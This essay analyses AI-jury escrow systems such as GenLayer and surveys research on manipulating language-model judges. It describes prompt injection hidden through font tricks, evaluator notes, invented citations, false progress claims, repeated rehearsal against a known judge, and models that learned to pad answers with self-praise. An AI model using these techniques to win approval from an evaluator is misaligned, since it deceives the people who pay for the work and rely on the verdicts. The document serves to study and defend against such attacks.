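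When validators compare numeric scores, the contract needs a tolerance, and a badly chosen one can change who gets paid. One of GenLayer's samples asks models to rate content from 0 to 10 and accepts scores that differ by one point, unless either score is zero. Suppose the heat-pump escrow pays for a score of at least 8, and four honest validators would each give the report a 7. A leader whose operator wants the provider to be paid proposes an 8. All four accept it because it is within one point of their own score. The contract stores the 8 and releases the $1,000, although four of the five validators scored the report below 8. To avoid this, the contract should compare the decision to pay instead of the score. GenLayer recommends comparing decisions or score bands for settlements.

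A developer can also disable the jury by accident. GenLayer warns against contracts whose validators check only the format of the leader's answer, because any false answer in the right format would pass. To save on fees, developers may even turn off the comparison and trust the leader. The parties therefore have to check the contract's code as well as the agreement. Even then, they may not know exactly what each model will be asked to do, since operators can rewrite the network's built-in prompts for comparing answers.

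### Appeals to larger juries

Anyone can appeal by posting a bond. Additional validators vote on whether to overturn the result. If they overturn it, a new leader proposes another result and a larger group votes on it. Each round doubles the group and adds one validator to keep the number odd, so it grows from five to 11, 23 and 47. It can reach 1,500, according to Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*. A successful appellant gets a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond.

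GenLayer's pages give conflicting accounts of who sits on the larger jury. One page describes "a fresh, larger validator set", but *Appeals Process* says the original validators vote again alongside the new ones.

The difference could decide a case. Suppose each validator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the original five don't change their minds. A fresh jury of 11 would reach the right verdict 98.8% of the time. In a combined jury of 11, if all of the original five were wrong, all six newcomers would have to be right to outvote them, which would happen 26% of the time. If three of the original five were wrong, the combined jury would reach the right verdict about 90% of the time.

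### Has the main network launched?

GenLayer claimed in a May 2025 post that its cases take less than an hour and typically cost less than a dollar, compared with up to 98 hours and $4,000 to $100,000 for a dispute on its competitor UMA. Unchained describes verdicts as taking minutes.

These averages can't come from disputes over real money on GenLayer's main network, because the company didn't have one at the time. In early 2026, GenLayer was still planning two more test networks, Bradbury and Clarke, and then final security audits before launching a main network. Unchained's undated summary also treats GenLayer as not yet live. The March version of Internet Court ran on a test network, with imitation dollars that anyone could create for free.

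The companies launched a standard in July, which doesn't show that the court is past testing. The Sociable reports no figures for users, cases or dollars in dispute. The court therefore appears to be still in testing, and its speed and cost under real use are unknown.

### Condorcet's theorem

GenLayer justifies its juries with a theorem by the 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single juror, and it approaches certainty as the jury grows. For five jurors who are each right 80% of the time, the probability of a correct majority is

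10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94.2%.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five jurors are right.

Language models' mistakes may not be independent, because developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose that in 15% of cases something misleads every model at once, such as a confident forecast built on a subtle error. If each model is still right 80% of the time overall, it must be right in about 94% of the remaining cases. The table compares the two situations.

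| Jurors | Correct verdicts with independent mistakes | Correct verdicts with a shared mistake in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | Just under 85% |
| 23 | 99.9% | Just under 85% |

If jurors share mistakes, a jury can be right at most 85% of the time, even with 1,500 members. The first appeal raises accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when mistakes are independent, but by only about 0.2 points when they are shared.

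GenLayer expects the diversity of its models to keep them from making the same mistakes, but that diversity depends on which models operators choose to run. If 60% of validators chose the same good, cheap model, it would hold a majority on 68% of five-member juries and 75% of 11-member juries, so appeals would tend to strengthen its opinion.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* measured this in May 2026. Three models, given the same search results, answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the betting exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model that is called GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results tables.

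Individually, the models were right between 81.2% and 82.4% of the time. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 91% expected if the models' mistakes had been independent. Giving more weight to confident answers raised the vote's accuracy to 83.4%.

The models often failed on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% if their mistakes had been unrelated. All three models gave the same wrong answer to about 114 questions (9.6%), compared with about 0.6% if their mistakes had been independent. Any method of counting the votes would have gotten those questions wrong, so this jury could not have been right more than about 90% of the time.

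Some of the overlap came from the shared search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten articles the models received mentioned it, and all three answered "No". Other mistakes came from a shared reasoning habit. The models had figures implying that a budget bill would cut more than $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three still answered "No" because no article confirmed that the bill had become law.

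Under the March instructions, every validator on an Internet Court jury reads the same two submissions, so the jury is in much the same position as these three models. If the provider leaves out the one document that proves its case, a larger jury won't see it either. Validators that searched the web separately might make fewer identical mistakes.

Newer models would probably answer more of these questions correctly. That would make every jury more accurate, but it wouldn't show that the remaining mistakes are independent.

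### Debate and disagreement

Kleros's critics object that its jurors don't deliberate. Language models could easily deliberate, and the same study tried this by showing each model the others' reasoning and letting it revise its answer. Accuracy was only 76.1%, which the paper attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

The paper's counts don't support that explanation. The models changed their answers 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. But the final verdicts were wrong on about 80 more questions than the independent votes. Most of the loss must have occurred before the models received each other's arguments, even though that first round was supposed to be identical to the independent test. The experiment gives no evidence that debate helps or that it does much harm.

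Disagreement among the models was more useful as a warning that a verdict might be wrong. Unanimous verdicts were right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for split verdicts. On the 47% of questions where the models were unanimous and reported high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time.

An escrow could pay automatically on verdicts of that kind and send the others to people. If the same shares applied to its disputes, 53% would go to a human jury. At Kleros's $90 per jury, the cost averaged over all disputes would be about $47 each. GenLayer requires only a majority, so a three-to-two verdict releases the money just as a unanimous one does. The losing side can look at the revealed votes and treat a split as a reason to appeal, but it gets no such signal when all five models make the same mistake.

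### Agreement with UMA

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports a higher figure from a test of five models on 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed and then resolved. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
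|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Wen and colleagues treat UMA's outcome as the correct answer. In the Ukraine minerals market, this standard would have counted a model as wrong for correctly answering that there was no deal. In the market on Zelenskyy's suit, it would have rewarded a model for guessing how token holders would interpret an ambiguous word. A model that agrees with UMA 90% of the time could therefore be more or less accurate than the voters.

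The figures may not measure agreement with votes. A market needed only one dispute and a final outcome to be included, and on Polymarket the first dispute just restarts the process. Some of the 259 markets may never have gone to a vote by token holders. Many others may have been easy cases in which someone proposed an outcome too early.

The models may also have found the result through search. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a prompt doesn't stop a search engine from returning an article that reports the result.

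Consistency is easier to measure, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. Qwen Max disagreed with the final outcome in 28 markets and varied its answers in ten, so in at least 18 markets it gave the same dissenting answer three times. If those answers were wrong, a jury with three copies of Qwen Max would have given the same wrong answers.

The parties also can't count on a model to warn them that an agreement is likely to lead to a dispute. When Wen and colleagues gave four models only a market's rules and dates, the best model correctly predicted whether a dispute would follow 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many disputes seem to arise from later events rather than from wording that a careful reader could have fixed.

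### From news events to paid work

Both studies used questions about real events, usually ones that newspapers covered. Even on these questions, accuracy varied greatly by subject. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, the confidence-weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions, 79.4% of political questions and 58% of questions about companies. The company questions, perhaps the closest to a market report, numbered only 50.

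The heat-pump jury has a harder task, because it has to decide whether an analysis is sound and can't look up the answer in a news article. If it sees only what the two sides wrote about the report, it may have no way to judge the analysis. None of De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's nine judges could distinguish sound jobs from defective ones with the same description, and a jury of all nine would have done no better.

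A cheap court that makes mistakes also encourages unfair complaints. Suppose the heat-pump report is good, but the jury wrongly rejects work 17% of the time, roughly the error rate of the three models on Kalshi's questions. A client that disputes the report would recover $170 on average. The March instructions require no deposit to raise a dispute, so a dispute costs little more than the network fees.

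A deposit that goes to the provider if the client loses would fix this. If *e* is the chance of a wrong verdict and *V* is the price of the job, an unfair complaint doesn't pay when the deposit *L* satisfies

*e* × *V* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *L*, or *L* ≥ *V* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

For the $1,000 report, the deposit has to be about $205. If the jury were wrong only 2% of the time, $20 would be enough.

On a $10 job, the client would have to deposit only about $2, even with the less accurate jury. If GenLayer can keep its fees well below a dollar, both sides could afford to contest such a job, which they can't at Kleros, where a jury costs $90. A provider with many small jobs might accept a few wrong verdicts, but one with a single $1,000 report at stake has more reason to insist on a human appeal.

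## Experiments in manipulating a language-model judge

The language-model jury in the Kalshi test was wrong about 17% of the time, even though nobody had written the questions to mislead it. A paid deliverable such as the heat-pump report is a more dangerous input, because the provider controls every word the judge reads and earns $1,000 if the judge approves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats grant applications as adversary-controlled text for the same reason. Rewording a report costs cents, far less than the hundreds of dollars it could cost to bribe a human evaluator.

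A provider can hide instructions to the judge in the report. It can add features that judges tend to over-reward, such as confident language, citations and claims that the work is complete. It can also test many versions of the report on a copy of the judge and submit one that passes.

### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the report as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence in the report that looks like an instruction. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 898 papers submitted to AI conferences. They altered the font so that a person saw something harmless, such as a copyright notice, where software extracted an instruction to review the paper favourably. Twelve models then scored the papers out of 10.

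Of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had originally scored below 8, the instruction raised between 63% and 69% to at least 8, depending on the conference. For GPT-5.4, the figure was below 5% at every conference. But all the models were given the same one-sentence instruction, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would respond to a provider that tries several hundred different ones. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction mattered more than anything else, and the strongest version almost completely determined the score.

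The font trick is well suited to attacking an escrow because the text extracted for the judge differs from what the client sees. The client opens the file and finds nothing odd, and the file's hash matches the one on the blockchain. Giving the judge images of the pages instead of extracted text would probably stop this version of the attack, but not an instruction written in visible text deep in a long file.

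Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer judges in autumn 2026. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers and was instructed to ignore any claims about grading. Subramanian then added a note to the evaluator in the worse answer and counted how many correct verdicts changed.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
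| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| 14 decision models | 0% to 49% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 77.3% |

Decision models are cheap to run because they return probabilities for fixed questions without writing any text. The operator of an escrow for $5 jobs would be tempted to use one, or a small open model, and the escrow's vulnerability to manipulation would depend heavily on which model the operator picked. The larger models were mostly not swayed by the notes, but Subramanian wrote them in advance and didn't adjust them to each judge.

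The note often backfired. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the worse answer contained it, apparently because the model counted the note as evidence against that answer. A dishonest client could exploit this by planting such a note in the source files it gives the provider, hoping that an honest report will quote it.

### Confidence, citations and claims of success

In 2025, some language-model judges accepted answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only stock opening phrases. The judge scoring its answers kept marking them correct, even though it had the right answers for comparison. In later tests, GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark up to 35% of the time, and two large open models accepted one stock phrase in 60% to 90% of cases.

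Zhao and colleagues then retrained two judges with 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong. False approvals fell to nearly zero in most tests, even for phrases that weren't in the new examples. Taking a majority vote over several runs of an ordinary judge did not reliably help.

Those judges are now old, but developers still train models against language-model judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained this way learned to add long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. A provider's agent could therefore, without being asked, add praise for its own thoroughness to the heat-pump report.

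False claims of progress are better at misleading a language-model judge than a confident tone is. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 800 recordings of agents doing tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote each agent's running commentary but left its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one recording, an agent that needed a hotel from March 30 clicked March 31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the task as failed. When the researchers rewrote the commentary to include a claim that the site had confirmed the right date, the same judge marked the task as successful.

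When an agent's commentary claimed invented progress, the rate of false approvals rose by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and the open model GLM-4.1V. Commentary that only sounded more competent raised it by 5 to 10 points. A warning not to trust the commentary cut GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18. But strong warnings, or removing the commentary, also lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by 10 to 20 points. These defences mostly made the judges stricter, so an escrow that used them would refuse payment to honest providers more often.

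Giving the judge more information about the task doesn't necessarily help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a test of whether judges could distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no setup scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the complete correct specification. The judges tended to take confident closing statements and long sequences of actions as signs that the agent had finished.

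Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. Subramanian found that fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes text, including Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed more than half of the verdicts. Extra length left at least 94% of verdicts unchanged. A provider trying to get a poor report accepted would therefore do better to invent sources than to make the report longer.

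Rhetoric alone seems to have less effect. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rewrite 120 research papers to emphasise or play down six features, such as novelty. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed them. Emphasising the evidence raised the overall score the most, but only by about 0.3 points on average. Papers that already had high scores tended to lose points after a rewrite.

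A stricter reviewing prompt lowered the average score by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make rhetoric less effective. If an escrow pays for any score of 8 or above, a stricter prompt would fail more reports of every kind and leave a provider who writes persuasively with the same advantage over one who writes plainly.

### Rehearsal against a known judge

Suppose a judge wrongly approves 2% of bad reports. That sounds safe, but a provider with a copy of the judge can keep trying, as the travel agency could with a hotel's listing. If each version has an independent chance *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is

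1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each version independently has a *p* = 2% chance of passing, the provider has a 64% chance of finding a passing version among 50, and a 98% chance among 200. The escrow receives only the version that passed.

The provider needs 50 attempts on average, which cost $10 in total if each costs 20 cents to write and test. If researching an honest report would cost $300, rehearsing is cheaper unless the judge's error rate is below 0.20 / 300, or about 0.07%.

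Assuming independence may overstate the danger. The 2% could also arise because 4% of bad reports have a flaw that the judge overlooks in half of their versions, while it rejects every version of the rest. In that case, even a thousand attempts per report would succeed for only 4% of bad reports. On the other hand, a provider can read the judge's objections and revise the report to answer them, instead of making changes at random.

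*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise is the variation between runs, and bias is whatever the judge consistently over-rewards. A filler report that passed its rehearsal through noise alone still has only a 2% chance of passing the real evaluation, but one that passed because of a bias will probably pass again.

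An escrow can remove this protection by trying to make its judge trustworthy. The parties have good reason to agree on the model, the prompt and the random seed beforehand, because they then know how the work will be judged, and anyone can re-run the judge to confirm that the evaluator didn't invent the verdict. But a judge with a fixed seed gives the same answer in rehearsal as in the real evaluation, so a report that passes by luck in rehearsal is certain to pass again. As with re-executed work, the contract can prevent this by taking the seed from a block added after the report arrives, but that doesn't correct the judge's biases.

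*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting a research paper could raise its score from an AI reviewer. A program revised each paper in response to the reviewer's comments for up to eight rounds and kept the best version. It could change the framing and discussion but not the methods, data or results. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini as reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point out of 10, and the average gain was 1.21 points. On a smaller set reviewed by Sonnet 4.5, a single rewrite raised the scores of 28% of papers by at least one point, compared with 73% for repeated rewriting.

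One paper's score rose from 3 to 6. The reviewer had criticised it for using only two datasets. The new version described the two as complementary, and the reviewer then listed this as a strength.

The edits sometimes changed more than the presentation. People who compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers judged the scientific content unchanged in only 20. Conclusions and main claims had changed most, so some of the gain may have come from overclaiming. After the search, scores averaged only 5.3 to 6.0, and papers with serious gaps in their experiments stopped improving at around 5.0 to 5.5. Most of the rewritten papers would have fallen short of a pass mark of 8.

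In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built a program that chooses among eight style edits, learns which ones raise a judge's score, and uses those more often. With 25 attempts per answer, it raised the score in over 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a 9-point scale. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The experiment counted any increase as a success, which is a weak test because the best of 25 noisy scores will often beat the first by chance.

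Revising a report until a judge approves it can be legitimate. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that ten rounds of review and editing raised AI review scores, but notes that gaming is hard to distinguish from real improvement. If the judge measures quality well, the client should want providers to revise against it before they submit. Revision becomes a problem when the provider has no real improvements left to make and keeps revising to win approval.

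### Defences inside the judge's prompt

Few defences have been tested against an attacker that adapts to them. One that has is to surround the submitted text with special markers that the text itself can't contain, which show the judge where the evidence begins and ends. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), an attacker that knew the defence and could see the scores beat a screening model on 34 of 50 items with such markers and 47 without them.

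According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), filters that look for hidden commands recognise only command-like wording, and catching manipulation through content requires comparing the verdicts of several models. The adaptive attack in *Turning Bias into Bugs* also got past detectors and statistical corrections for style.

### Checking what the judge sees

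A judge can also fail because it never receives the relevant evidence. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) examined software that turns records of agents' work into text for a judge. The software omitted every structured tool call, where agents often record their actions, so 53 of the 60 steps under evaluation appeared blank.

The usual safeguards did not detect the missing calls. The files matched their recorded hashes, and two separately written checking programs passed them. With the calls missing, Claude Opus 5 consistently flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps when it saw the record only up to each step. With the calls restored, it flagged 20. It had usually declined to judge the blank steps, but other models sometimes flagged them as errors, including some that were correct.

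Xia and colleagues propose that the operator run four tests to confirm that required content survives conversion, that each checker catches violations of its own rules, that a failed check stops the process, and that the judge reads exactly the file that passed. In trials with 19 deliberately introduced faults, added controls stopped 18 before anything reached the judge's position, and the other was a leftover script that never ran. The researchers didn't test an adversary, but a provider could hide its worst figures from the judge by putting them in a table format that the conversion drops.

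Showing the judge more of the work can greatly improve its ability to detect faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, introduced faults into records from a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, and a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply couldn't distinguish these runs from correct ones. The same model, shown the steps and told to check each one, caught every fault of these four types and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. The program that inserted the faults didn't try to disguise them, so a provider that writes its own record could hide faults better.

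### Secret and randomly chosen judges

A provider that can't identify the judge model can still rehearse on a different one. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, rewritten papers gained an average of 1.42 points from the model used in rehearsal and 0.88 from models not used in rehearsal. Secrecy therefore removed less than 40% of the gain. The gains varied widely between pairs of models. Papers tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.93 points when Sonnet 4 judged them, while papers tuned on GPT-5 mini gained only 0.13 when Sonnet 4.5 judged them. *Turning Bias into Bugs* found that its style edits transferred poorly because each judge had its own weaknesses. A secret judge from a different developer probably offers more protection than another version of a well-known model.

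The contract could instead publish a list of five judges and draw one after the report arrives. A version of the report that fools only one judge has about one chance in five of passing, so the provider will look for a version that fools all five. If each judge wrongly passes 2% of bad versions independently, only about one version in 300 million will fool all five. But if 1% of versions mislead all five at once, because the models share errors, the provider needs about 100 attempts.

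Secrecy also hurts honest providers, who can't find out beforehand what the judge will reward. As with hidden tests, the evaluator could commit to the model and prompt by publishing a hash, but revealing them afterwards helps the next provider rehearse. Anyone who knows the secret can also sell it.

A secret judge may be more useful for monitoring. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming during training by having a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers as the training judge. If the gap between the two scores grows, the model is probably learning to game the training judge. An escrow platform could compare two judges' scores for a provider's deliveries over several months, but this wouldn't stop a provider that cheats once and opens a new address.

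### Reference answers and tools

A reference answer lets the judge compare the work on more than style. When Subramanian supplied a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 decision models chose the better answer in over 90% of difficult pairs. One of them, Jev, had lost 12.9 points of accuracy when the worse answer was more elaborate, and the reference almost eliminated this loss. But these tests did not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts, and the judges that accepted stock phrases in 2025 also had reference answers.

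Nobody has a reference answer for the whole heat-pump report, but the client could buy ten of its figures from another source, keep them secret and compare them with the provider's. This check would expose invented sales data but not a weak conclusion.

A program that opens every link would catch many of the fake citations that still sway leading models, and another could recalculate the totals. *Gaming the Judge* likewise recommends that judges verify claims against observable evidence. A provider can adapt by citing real pages that don't support its claims, or by publishing a page of its own. If the judge reads that page, the provider can hide instructions there too.

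### Human spot checks

A person who checks some of the reports after the judge has approved them can make rehearsal unprofitable. Let *r* be the share of jobs checked, *h* the chance that the person recognises filler, *V* the price of the job, *C* the cost of doing it honestly and *k* the cost of rehearsing. Suppose a provider that fails the check loses both the payment and a stake *S*. If the judge approves honest work and rehearsed filler alike, cheating doesn't pay when

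*r* × *h* × (*V* + *S*) ≥ *C* − *k*.

For the heat-pump report, *C* is $300 and *k* is $10. If an expert checks 5% of jobs and recognises filler 80% of the time, the stake must be at least $6,250. Checking 20% of jobs reduces that minimum to about $810. If each review costs a third of the job's price, checks cost an average of $17 per job at the 5% rate and $67 at the 20% rate.

Experts also reject good work, as the maintainers in METR's study did about a third of the time. At that rate, if the expert checks one job in five, an honest provider would lose its payment and stake on more than 6% of jobs. The contract could take the stake only for clear misconduct, such as hidden instructions or invented sources, and withhold just the payment for poor work. But then a provider that submits rehearsed filler without such misconduct would have no stake at risk, and the expert would have to check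 about 36% of jobs to deter it, at an average cost of $121 per job.
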